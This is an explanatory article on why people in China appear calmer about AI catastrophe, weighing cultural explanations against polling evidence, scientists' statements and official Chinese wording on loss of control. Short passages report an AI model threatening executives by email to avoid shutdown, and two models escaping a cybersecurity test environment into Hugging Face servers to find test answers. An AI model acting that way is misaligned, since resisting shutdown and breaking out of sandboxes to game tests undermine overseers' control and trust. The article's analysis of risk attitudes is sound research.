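# Why attitudes to AI catastrophe seem calmer in China: cultural and philosophical explanations and their critics

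## What is said about China and the fear of AI catastrophe?

The Chinese public is among the most hopeful about artificial intelligence (AI). In polls, people in China are far more likely than Americans to expect AI to do more good than harm, and warnings that AI could end human life have been less prominent in public debate in China than in the United States. Some writers attribute the difference to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought, some to the stories people grow up with, and some to expectations of technology formed during decades of fast economic growth. Others doubt that culture explains much of the difference, or that attitudes in China are really calmer.

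In *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, March 2026), the China correspondent Vivian Wang asks why attitudes to AI seem calmer in China. A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in disaster for humanity. The article begins with Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. Hollywood film-makers and writers who saw its clips said their jobs were fast becoming obsolete. In China, shares in short-video companies rose, and the director Jia Zhangke made a short film with the tool and wrote that he was not worried about technology replacing movies. The article's explanations are mostly practical: AI products that are useful and usually free, a government that promotes them and may silence pessimists, national pride, and a population used to sudden change.

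*Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn't*, an article in the Chinese history and culture newsletter Old North Whale Review, asks "why AI never triggers a deeper fear beyond unemployment" in China. It grants that people there worry about their jobs, and notes that others profit from that worry by selling courses to anxious office workers. But it says that the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI who now speaks of an existential threat, have rarely started a serious conversation among the Chinese public or in the industry.

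At least one American warning of AI catastrophe has reached Chinese readers. In September 2026 three researchers at the American company Anthropic said publicly that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days after the American outlet Axios reported this, the Chinese news site Guangming Online ran a Global Times story about it with "Doomsday Warning" in the headline, which Cowhig (2026) translated on a blog about the Chinese press. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo's report from Beijing in The Straits Times, includes the remark that such predictions feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China.

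### Catastrophe and ordinary harm

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "fear" for quite different worries. **AI catastrophe** means harm from AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A lost job, a fraud with a cloned voice or a biased loan decision is an ordinary harm, even if it is severe for the person affected. **Loss of control** means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It is a catastrophe in itself only if it is permanent, so an AI agent's brief escape from its test environment would count as an incident. A catastrophe can also happen without loss of control, since people could use an obedient system to kill on a huge scale. **Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Many loss-of-control scenarios start from it because such a system may also be able to get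 round its makers' attempts to switch it off.

By these definitions, the article about missing doomers is mostly about something other than catastrophe. Respondents to the survey it cites weighed AI's benefits against its risks in general, and the worries it reports concern jobs, copyright, sexual deepfakes and dependence on AI companions. It comes closest to catastrophe where it quotes Xi Jinping's warning that AI must not "spiral out of control". Even that phrase is ambiguous, because it comes just after a passage about employment, mental health and the Communist Party's grip on power. Control could mean people's ability to stop the machine or the Party's ability to stop the people who use it. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke took Beijing's more immediate fear to be losing the second kind of control, so that humans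 tear society apart with AI's help.

Kuo wrote in her report that in Beijing the response to a rogue AI could be simple: pull the plug, black out the internet and haul in whoever was responsible. Someone who reasons this way accepts that an AI might go rogue but assumes the state would win, which is a belief about the state as much as about AI.

Ordinary harms from AI, such as job losses, cause plenty of alarm in China. Taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against driverless cabs by hailing them and cancelling the rides until the system seized up. Semafor discussed the protest alongside a wider "morbid obsession with being left behind". ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes a program called colleague.skill, whose developer promised to "distill" co-workers so that they would go on delivering value after AI had replaced them. Memes on the same theme have spread widely.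 In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, the policy researcher Matt Sheehan reports a deep anxiety about employment that set in after the Covid lockdowns ended and the promised recovery only partly arrived.

The claim that people in China are not afraid of AI is therefore false. The narrower claim that they worry less about catastrophe, whatever they feel about their jobs, may still be true, and if so, it needs an explanation.

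### Which people?

In this debate, "the Chinese" can mean a few thousand respondents to an online poll, a professor of Daoism, the founder of an AI company or the editors of a Party journal. Five groups need to be discussed separately.

- **The public.** Polls speak to this group, and it is far from uniform. ChinaTalk found the sharpest worry among young people who were starting or seeking office careers. Civil servants with near-total job security had less to fear, and a former organiser for the Communist Youth League said that by the end of 2025 the staff were writing more than 80% of their speeches and meeting summaries with the chatbot DeepSeek.
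- **Philosophers.** Some of them are relaxed about machines that outdo people. Zhao Tingyang, an influential philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is not: the newsletter ChinAI gave a whole issue to a translation of Zhao's long essay on the risks of superintelligence.
- **AI scientists.** Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has spoken of "existential risks" from large language models, as Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, reported. Several leading figures in the field went on to found a body for the safety of the most advanced systems, whose history Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) tell in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.
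- **Company staff.** On the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, gave the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". In plainer words, they expect AI that can do most of what people can do, and have not taken to heart the idea of AI far beyond that.
- **Party officials.** Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Yet in November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

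Evidence about one group does not carry over to others, and the silence of company founders is an especially poor guide to attitudes about AI catastrophe. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews, and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree tells every interviewer that he builds humanoids for money. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) interprets this as a lesson learned from watching what happens to executives who appear too independent, though it could look like a lack of interest in catastrophe.

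Writers who argue from philosophy are the most prone to applying an explanation of one group to another. A scholar's reading of an ancient text may explain why that scholar is calm about AI, but it does little to explain a delivery driver's answers to a poll unless the idea has also reached the driver through school, family, religion or entertainment.

### Three explanations from culture

A **culturalist explanation** traces a group's attitudes to its inherited ideas, values or stories rather than to its circumstances, institutions or the information it has. Three such explanations recur in writing about China and AI.

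One explanation appeals to three philosophical traditions. Confucianism, which goes back to Confucius, centres on moral self-cultivation, family duties and a well-ordered society. Daoism, which looks back to Laozi and Zhuangzi, counsels people to live in accord with the *dao*, the "way" by which the world runs of itself. Chinese Buddhism grew from teachings that arrived from India during the Han dynasty, about two thousand years ago, and holds that all things are impermanent and that every sentient being deserves compassion. Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, finds non-anthropocentrism in all three, the view that human beings are not above or apart from the rest of the world. The argument is that people who never saw humans as supreme have less to lose if something more intelligent appears.

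Another explanation concerns stories, especially science fiction. In *The People’s Republic of Techno-Optimists*, published in The Ideas Letter, the technology analyst Selina Xu contrasts the killer robot of *The Terminator* with a Chinese tradition that runs from Liang Qichao's unfinished 1902 novel, about a future China that has become a prosperous superpower, to Liu Cixin's stories of vast engineering projects to prevent extinction. The artist Wendi Yan writes in *Do AIs Long for a Self-Generating World?* that she grew up in China without any equivalent of the golem, the clay figure of Jewish legend that comes to life. In the version she heard from the founder of an AI safety company, the golem kills its makers.

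The remaining explanation is techno-optimist developmentalism, the belief that technology drives national and personal progress and that falling behind is the main danger. Chinese schoolchildren learn that "backwardness brings on beatings", a lesson tied to the Opium Wars and the century of foreign domination that followed. People who believe this will see more danger in stopping AI than in building it.

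Developmentalism is only partly a cultural explanation. The saying about beatings is an inherited idea, but people also learn about progress from their own lives. The grandmother of the technology writer Afra Wang once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops on a smartphone. If such experience produces the optimism, any population that had grown rich as fast would share it, even without a Confucian tradition or a history that included the Opium Wars.

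### Explanations that do without culture

Some writers attribute the calm to present circumstances. Chinese companies may have less to fear so far. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reported that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the electronics company Huawei, wondered aloud whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American developers were debating. Most people use AI for help with everyday tasks, and Bai Guo, a professor at a business school in Shanghai, told The New York Times that consumers already find it useful and interesting. An advantage of this explanation is its clear prediction that the calm should fade as Chinese systems catch up and accidents happen in China.

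State messaging is another possible explanation. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared founding documents and found that American and European ones present AI as a source of risk, while China's 2017 development plan presents it as a mission that serves the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". Censors have also removed posts about self-driving car crashes and articles that criticised the country's AI policy, and China does not allow independent trade unions, which have been among AI's loudest critics in the West. These controls could make people less worried, or they could leave people as worried as anyone else but make the worry harder to hear, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Yaqiu Wang leans towards the second explanation, describing the quiet as "control, not consent".

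The apparent calm may reflect poor polling. Zilan Qian argues in the magazine Asterisk that the usual questions cannot distinguish enthusiasm for AI from fear of being left behind by it. Another problem is that a question about whether AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks does not mention extinction or loss of control, so a person could answer "benefits" and still think catastrophe likely.

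These accounts and a cultural one can all be partly true, but they do not all explain the same thing. If the measurement is wrong, there may be no difference to explain. If people hide their worry, an account has to explain why they stay silent. Culture and circumstance are directly competing explanations only if the difference is real and people feel it privately.

### What a culturalist explanation must show

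An explanation from culture has to establish three things:

1. There is a real difference in attitude between the groups under comparison.
2. There is a cultural trait that is present in one place and weaker in the other.
3. The trait causes the attitude.

Most essays on China and AI concentrate on cultural differences. They quote a classic or describe a film, compare it with a Western counterpart, and leave the reader to infer how the difference affects attitudes to AI catastrophe. But two countries can differ in both culture and attitudes to AI without the two differences being related.

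Two societies can differ in both their folklore and their fears without the folklore causing the difference in fear. Suppose careful surveys show that people on the imaginary island of Norra are much less afraid of flying than people on the island of Sund. Norran children grow up with tales of heroes who ride on the backs of geese, while children on Sund hear about a boy who built wings and drowned. A writer concludes that the tales made the Norrans calm. But Norra's airline has not had an accident in forty years, and Sund's has had two since spring. Norrans who grew up abroad and never heard the tales are just as calm as those at home, and people on Sund were calm too until the first crash, so the tales did not produce the difference.

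The case also suggests three kinds of evidence that would support the third item. Within one country, people who strongly have the trait should be calmer than people of the same age, income and schooling who don't. People in other countries that share the trait should also be somewhat calmer. And exposing people to the idea or the story in an experiment should change how worried they are.

In September 2026 Beijing was dismissing American warnings as "fearmongering", but by November an essay in *Qiushi* was warning of a threat to human survival. The essay may reflect only the journal's view, and it did not call for slowing down. Still, inherited ideas change too slowly to explain a shift within two months. An old tradition could explain why official alarm started from a low level, but its rise must have a more recent cause.

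## Do ordinary people in China worry less about AI catastrophe?

Cultural explanations assume that attitudes really differ, and nearly all the evidence of a difference among ordinary people comes from polls. The polls leave little doubt that people in China expect more good from AI than Americans do. It is much harder to tell whether they are also less afraid of extinction or loss of control, because pollsters have seldom asked them. In two Chinese surveys that did ask about a threat to human existence, 17% of respondents saw such a threat in one and 68% in the other.

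### What the large surveys ask

Most of the figures in circulation come from Ipsos, a polling company that surveys people in about 30 countries on AI every year. It asks whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In the results published in January 2022, 78% agreed in China and 35% in the United States. The figures for 2024 were 83% and 39%, which Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reprinted in its yearly AI Index. The latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), uses an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults conducted between 21 March and 4 April 2025. In it, China is nine points above its 2022 level, at about 87%. Articles give conflicting numbers mainly because they quote different years. The gap between the two countries hardly moved between 2022 and 2024, from 43 points to 44.

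The gap is narrower, though still large, in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In China 69% said that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% in the United States. The fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The Chinese figure is 14 points lower than in the Ipsos results for 2024, and the American one only 4 points lower. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the narrowing. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with a favourable statement, while the Melbourne team asked them to weigh benefits against risks on a scale with a midpoint that undecided people could choose.

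Neither question is about catastrophe. The Melbourne researchers asked how benefits and risks compared "for you personally", either for AI in general or for a particular use, such as healthcare or human resources. People asked about those uses are unlikely to think of human extinction. The researchers also asked how concerned people were about thirteen possible harms, which included hacking, job loss, misinformation, biased decisions and environmental damage, but not extinction or loss of control.

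Concern about these ordinary harms was lower in China than in any of the other 46 countries, but it was still 67%, against 79% worldwide. The gap was wider on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, with 69% in China saying they do, against 42% worldwide. Chinese respondents therefore stood out more for expecting benefits than for lacking worry. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG summary for China, 51% said they had experienced or observed negative outcomes from AI, and 63% thought regulation necessary, although 69% considered existing safeguards sufficient.

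### What students at two elite universities thought in 2024

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, asked people in China about extinction, but their respondents were elite students rather than ordinary people. Between 18 and 20 April 2024, they surveyed 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua University, the country's two most prestigious universities. The students answered through Treehole, an online platform at each university that only current students can enter, and gave their WeChat IDs to receive 3 to 20 yuan (at most $2.80). About 60% were men, which Corvino and Li think is close to the true proportion.

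Their answers to six of the questions, in rounded percentages, were:

| Statement or proposal | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85 | 9 | 6 |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 12 | 7 |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 18 | 33 |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35 | 21 | 43 |
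| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26 | 14 | 61 |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17 | 19 | 64 |

Most of these students were hopeful about AI and did not expect it to threaten humanity. But a large majority wanted regulation and doubted that AI would be safe if the two countries did not cooperate. Both answers match Chinese government policy, so caution may partly explain them. Support for regulation is not unique to China, however. Corvino and Li cite an American poll from November 2022 in which 82% also wanted it.

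Corvino and Li also asked the students to rank the most likely causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. AI also came last in an April 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, from which Corvino and Li had taken the question almost word for word. The students' ranking is therefore not evidence of a Chinese peculiarity. It doesn't prove that the students and the Americans were equally calm either, because two groups can rank dangers in the same order while one is far more frightened of them all.

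Americans were less worried than Chinese students on one question. Rethink Priorities asked American adults how much they worried, in daily life, about the effects AI could have on their lives, and 72% worried little or not at all. When Corvino and Li used the same wording with students in China, only 49% gave the less worried answers, and 31% reported concern. This is the survey's closest match in wording between the two countries, and the result goes against the usual view that people in China are calmer about AI. However, the question concerns everyday life, and a person can worry about finding a job without thinking about extinction.

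When the students ranked the risks of AI itself, surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first choices, with 27%. Existential risk received the second most, but it fell to third, behind misinformation, when Corvino and Li combined all the rankings.

The students answered the survey more than two years before *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival, and before most people had seen AI agents do a day's work unaided. Corvino and Li expected opinion to shift as the technology changed. Their figures cannot establish what students at the same universities think in December 2026.

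### A survey in which most people saw an existential risk

Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, got a very different result. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, where Kang Sun is a research fellow. From May to July 2021, well before ChatGPT, they circulated an online questionnaire, partly through their WeChat contacts, and collected 1,032 valid responses. By "strong AI" they meant both AI that can do everything a human can and superintelligence. Of the respondents, 68% said strong AI posed a risk to human existence, and those outside the AI field were more likely to think so than those who worked in it. In the written comments, the most common worry was that people would be unable to control such a system, and some respondents wrote about enslavement and "machine tyranny".

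Yet 77% thought that strong AI should be developed. Even if this group included all of the 32% who did not see an existential risk, the remaining 45% of the sample wanted strong AI and also thought it endangered human existence (assuming that nearly everyone answered both questions). These people would all have appeared calm in a poll that covered only whether AI should go ahead. About 69% also believed that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans, so at least 37% believed both this and that it posed an existential risk.

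Zeng and Sun found that 68% of their Chinese sample saw a threat to humanity, while Corvino and Li found that only 17% of theirs did. The samples differ, since 29% of Zeng and Sun's respondents were AI scholars or worked in AI research and development, and people chose for themselves whether to take part. The questions differ at least as much. Zeng and Sun asked people to imagine a machine at or beyond the human level and say whether it would pose a risk, and most of their respondents did not expect such a machine before 2050. Someone who thinks strong AI would be deadly but is a century away can consistently answer yes to Zeng and Sun and tell Corvino and Li that they are not worried.

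Two years later, the same center, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, asked people in China about a pause in AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports the results of the center's anonymous questionnaire, which 566 people had filled in by 4 April. Of these, 27% supported the proposed pause, another 6% wanted a pause on all large models, 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it would not work.

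Americans were more supportive of a pause. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov tried three wordings of a question about a six-month pause, and 57% to 61% of respondents were in favour, with 19% to 22% against. But unlike the Chinese center, YouGov did not offer "it would not work" as an answer. Among those who took a side, support was 52% for the center's respondents, 45% for Corvino and Li's students and 72% for the Americans who saw YouGov's plainest wording. Support was therefore 20 points lower among the center's respondents than among the Americans, and 27 points lower among the students, not far from the raw gaps of 24 and 22 points.

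The gap is in support for one policy, a pause, and opposing a pause is poor evidence that someone is unworried about AI. Of the Chinese respondents who opposed it, 83% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, as did 91% of all respondents. Some opponents wrote that the challenges were real and that people should meet them without stopping development, while others thought stopping was impossible. Some supporters of a pause wrote that they feared the enslavement of humanity or the destruction of the world, so at least some people in China were familiar with these ideas by the spring of 2023.

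### The students' 17% beside YouGov's 44%

Corvino and Li compare the students' 17% with a figure from the same YouGov poll, which surveyed 1,000 adult US citizens between 7 and 11 April 2023. When asked how likely AI was to end humanity, 17% of the Americans said very likely and 27% said somewhat likely, for a total of 44%. That is 27 points higher than the students' figure, but the comparison has several flaws, which do not all bias it in the same direction.

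**Wording.** The American figure measures how likely people thought the end of humanity was. Corvino and Li asked how worried the students were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", then reported the answers as agreement or disagreement. A closer match in the same YouGov poll asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, and 46% of Americans were concerned. Fewer of the students agreed with their statement, even though a threat is a weaker claim than an end. Softer wording can raise the American number considerably. In a Reuters poll of 4,415 American adults, described in HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*, 61% said that AI posed risks to humanity and 22% disagreed, though HotHardware pointed out that some of them may have been thinking of jobs.

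The answer scales may explain part of the gap. An American with a mild fear could choose "somewhat likely" and join the 44%, while a student with a mild fear could choose the neutral answer and be left out of the 17%. If every neutral or unsure student were counted as worried, the Chinese figure would rise to 36% and the gap would shrink to 8 points. That is an extreme assumption, and the scales can't explain any more of the gap than that.

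The YouGov poll came within weeks of the open letter, when warnings of the end of the world were in the news. When YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 American adults in November, 43% were very or somewhat concerned. In another YouGov survey at the end of 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, the figure was 36%. Corvino and Li did their survey between these two dates, so the right American figure for comparison is probably about 40%. American and Chinese opinion may both have moved a long way since then.

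The students were young, and in the United States young adults were the most worried, with 60% of those under 30 at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Concern was also higher among Americans who often used AI tools (63%) than among those who never did (37%). Correcting for age and AI use would therefore widen the gap between the students and the American public. Nobody can correct for the students' selection by two highly competitive universities, because YouGov did not poll a similar group of American students. Tsinghua's students, who reported more familiarity with AI, were less likely than Peking's to think that it would overtake human intelligence. Students at an American engineering school might also be less worried than the American public.

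The gap ranges from zero to more than 40 points, depending on which of these corrections one makes. It is zero if one counts every undecided student as worried and uses the American figure from late 2024. Most other choices leave a gap of about 20 points or more. These students were therefore probably less worried about extinction than Americans of their age, but the figure of 27 points depends on which two numbers happened to be available. Someone who had only Zeng and Sun's survey could have compared its 68% with the same 44% and concluded that people in China were more worried.

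The American figure of 44% also probably overstates how worried people were. In the same poll, 62% said that an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Respondents evidently chose "somewhat likely" quite readily, and few of the 44% can have been living as though they expected AI to kill them.

Part of the remaining gap may come from different expectations of AI. Half of the students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, while 67% of American adults surveyed by Rethink Priorities thought this at least moderately likely. If we assume, as a rough simplification, that only people who expect superhuman AI fear extinction from it, then about a third of the students who expected it also saw a threat, compared with about two-thirds of the Americans. The American rate would then be about 1.9 times the students',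 down from about 2.5 times among all respondents. This comparison is only a sketch because the surveys used different scales, but it suggests that some of the students' calm came from doubt that AI would surpass humans and had little to do with how they felt about living alongside a superior machine.

### Who is missing, and what the words mean

The large international surveys also have a sampling problem. Stanford HAI warns that the Melbourne survey was conducted online, and that such surveys can over-represent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. The Chinese answers suggest that this may have happened there. More than 80% of the Chinese employees in the sample said they used AI regularly at work, and well over half of the Chinese respondents reported some training in AI, against 39% worldwide. The researchers found that the differences between richer and poorer countries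 held when they controlled for age and education, but those controls cannot supply the views of people who are not online.

The people missing from these surveys may be less worried about extinction than those included. In the American results, people who had never used AI were less concerned about it than frequent users. An elderly villager who has never used a chatbot may have no opinion about superintelligence. Leaving such people out could make China look both more hopeful about AI's benefits and more afraid of extinction than it is. The problem is acute in the center's pause survey, where 92% of respondents already knew about large AI models in the week after the open letter.

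Translation adds further doubt. Corvino and Li could not render "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI" (*qianyan rengong zhineng*, 前沿人工智能), which suggests an advanced product more than an upheaval in human history. "Existential risk" is even harder to translate. One Chinese rendering, *cunzai fengxian* (存在风险), is also the ordinary way of saying that a risk exists, so a respondent could say yes to a question about extinction while thinking of fraud or unemployment.

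People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, and if this habit were stronger in China it would inflate the Ipsos results. It probably contributes something, as the lower Chinese figure on the Melbourne team's balanced scale suggests, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In 2025, fewer than half of Ipsos's Chinese respondents agreed that AI products make them nervous, and most of Corvino and Li's students disagreed that AI could threaten the human race. People who agreed with everything would have agreed with these statements too. Fear of giving a politically unwelcome answer is a separate problem, and the students' WeChat IDs did not lessen it.

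### How large a gap do the polls establish?

Chinese respondents are consistently much more hopeful about AI's benefits than Americans are. The gap was 34 points in the Melbourne survey and 44 in the Ipsos results for 2024, and no plausible correction for sampling or phrasing would remove it. These figures don't show what respondents count as a benefit.

These surveys don't establish how many people in China fear an AI catastrophe. People in the large samples answered questions about products, personal benefits and ordinary harms. Those who answered questions about human existence were students at two universities and volunteers with an unusual interest in AI. The students' answers give some reason to think that educated young people in China were less afraid than their American counterparts in 2024, perhaps by 20 points or more. The answers from Zeng and Sun's respondents give equally good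 reason to doubt that people in China find the idea of an existential risk foreign or absurd. Within China, results differed by 51 points between surveys with different questions and samples, nearly twice the gap between the students and the Americans.

A better survey would not be hard to design. It would ask random samples in both countries the same two questions in the same month, one about extinction and one about permanent loss of control, with a neutral answer available in both languages. It would also ask how likely people think superhuman AI is, to separate those who trust such a machine from those who do not believe in it. Until someone publishes such results, a culturalist who tries to explain why the Chinese public does not fear AI catastrophe is explaining something that may be true of some students but is unproven for everyone else.

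## Do Chinese scientists and officials take catastrophe seriously?

Several of China's most senior computer scientists take catastrophe seriously and have been saying so in print since 2021. Officials have moved more slowly. Xi Jinping spoke publicly about losing control of AI in July 2026, and the Party's theory journal mentioned a threat to human survival in November. It is harder to judge how seriously officials take these risks, because they have so far imposed few requirements that would slow Chinese companies down.

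### What the scientists signed

In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory and a dean at Peking University, published a paper with colleagues on artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wrote that such a system might repeatedly improve its own design in an "intelligence explosion" that would take it far beyond human ability. Without enough countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

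In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2024) treats this paper as an early sign of a wider shift. Its argument was already familiar abroad, but Gao was an unusually influential person to make it. He sat on several government scientific advisory bodies. As of 2024, he was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party.

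The shift accelerated after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In October 2023 Andrew Yao and two other Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, co-wrote a paper that warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" and called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another co-author was Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy who chaired an advisory committee on AI at China's science ministry.

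Shortly afterwards Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists signed a joint statement at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines that developers of the most advanced systems should not cross. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, was among those who signed it. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, also advised the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio led for the British government.

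Signing a joint statement is easy, and a text that many people must accept tends to use wording nobody objects to. Yao has gone further when speaking alone. In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". His example, according to Fu, was a model that had tried to avoid being shut down by sending threatening emails to company executives.

The scientists disagree about how urgent the risk is. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted research to turn towards safety at once. A machine can be deadly by default and still be decades away, so Gao's position is consistent, but it gives a government much less reason to act.

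These opinions carry more political weight than similar ones would in the United States. Professors fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and company executives have less say in policy than their American counterparts. Sheehan found that leading university groups also produced much of China's technical work on safety, while its leading AI companies produced relatively little.

### An institute that does not test models

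In February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, some of these scientists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and its address is at Tsinghua University. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, translating as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

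Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA did not test advanced models for dangerous abilities when Singer and colleagues studied it in 2025. It mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government. Some of its member organisations do run tests, some of which check whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Another member belongs to the industry ministry and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to argue for development against the safety advocates.

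They think the experts involved in CnAISDA are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. If they are right, CnAISDA is good evidence that some Chinese scientists take catastrophe seriously, but weak evidence that the government does.

### How the official wording changed

The Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), also means security. For years Party leaders called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan judged from the context that they mostly had national security and sovereign control in mind. An official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of hackers, foreign chips or forbidden political content, so the wording around the term matters. Sheehan quotes several official statements. MIRI, an American group that wants governments to cooperate against the danger of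 superintelligence, also quotes several in its collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

| Date | Who spoke, and with what authority | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | An expert committee of the science ministry, in non-binding ethical norms | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |
| July 2023 | China's ambassador to the United Nations, to the Security Council | "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments" |
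| October 2023 | Xi Jinping, in an initiative on global AI governance | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| July 2024 | The Party leadership, in a plan for economic and social policy that it issues about every five years | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| January 2025 | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, at the World Economic Forum in Davos | AI must not become a "Pandora's Box" |

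The 2024 plan is the most authoritative of these texts, but it is vague. It places the clause on AI in a passage about disasters, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan inferred that the clause refers to large threats to the public, not politically unwelcome chatbot answers. But an official explainer then listed risks to employment, privacy and international norms, while a commentary in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, discussed how to keep large models controllable. The Politburo's 2025 study session on AI had a different emphasis. According to the official summary, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the leadership wanted AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications" as well as safe and fair.

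In late January 2026 Xi told Party leaders that new technology must not "spiral out of control". Newspapers, including The Star in *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), reported this as a warning about AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies disagrees, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, that the remark was part of a discussion of future technologies in general.

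By July there was less doubt about the subject. On 8 July Xi told an audience of Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes his tone as shifting from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". On 17 July he told the World AI Conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Arcesati knows of no earlier mention by Xi of losing control of AI specifically.

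No one in China speaks with more authority than Xi, but his warning took up half a sentence near the end of the speech, after offers of 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for thirty of them. He did not mention superintelligence or extinction. He also urged countries to encourage open-source AI. Someone very frightened of losing control would be unlikely to recommend that, because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copied it.

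Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" may be more revealing, because inherent risks presumably come from the system itself rather than its misuse. Arcesati takes the distinction as a possible sign of worry about flaws in model design, but she doubts that China's leaders share the international concern about misaligned AI. The day before the speech, the Party's theory journal published an essay with a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power. A society could lose that kind of control even if its AI systems followed every instruction.

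A week after Xi's speech, the journal's website published a commentary on an escape by two OpenAI models. During a cybersecurity test, the models had broken out of their closed environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for material about the test. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong presented doubters' views but concluded that loss of control was a real risk and no longer science fiction. Zhong also used the incident politically, blaming it on an American policy that puts the market ahead of safety.

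### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest official text so far appeared in the theory journal *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even pose major risks "that threaten human survival". According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

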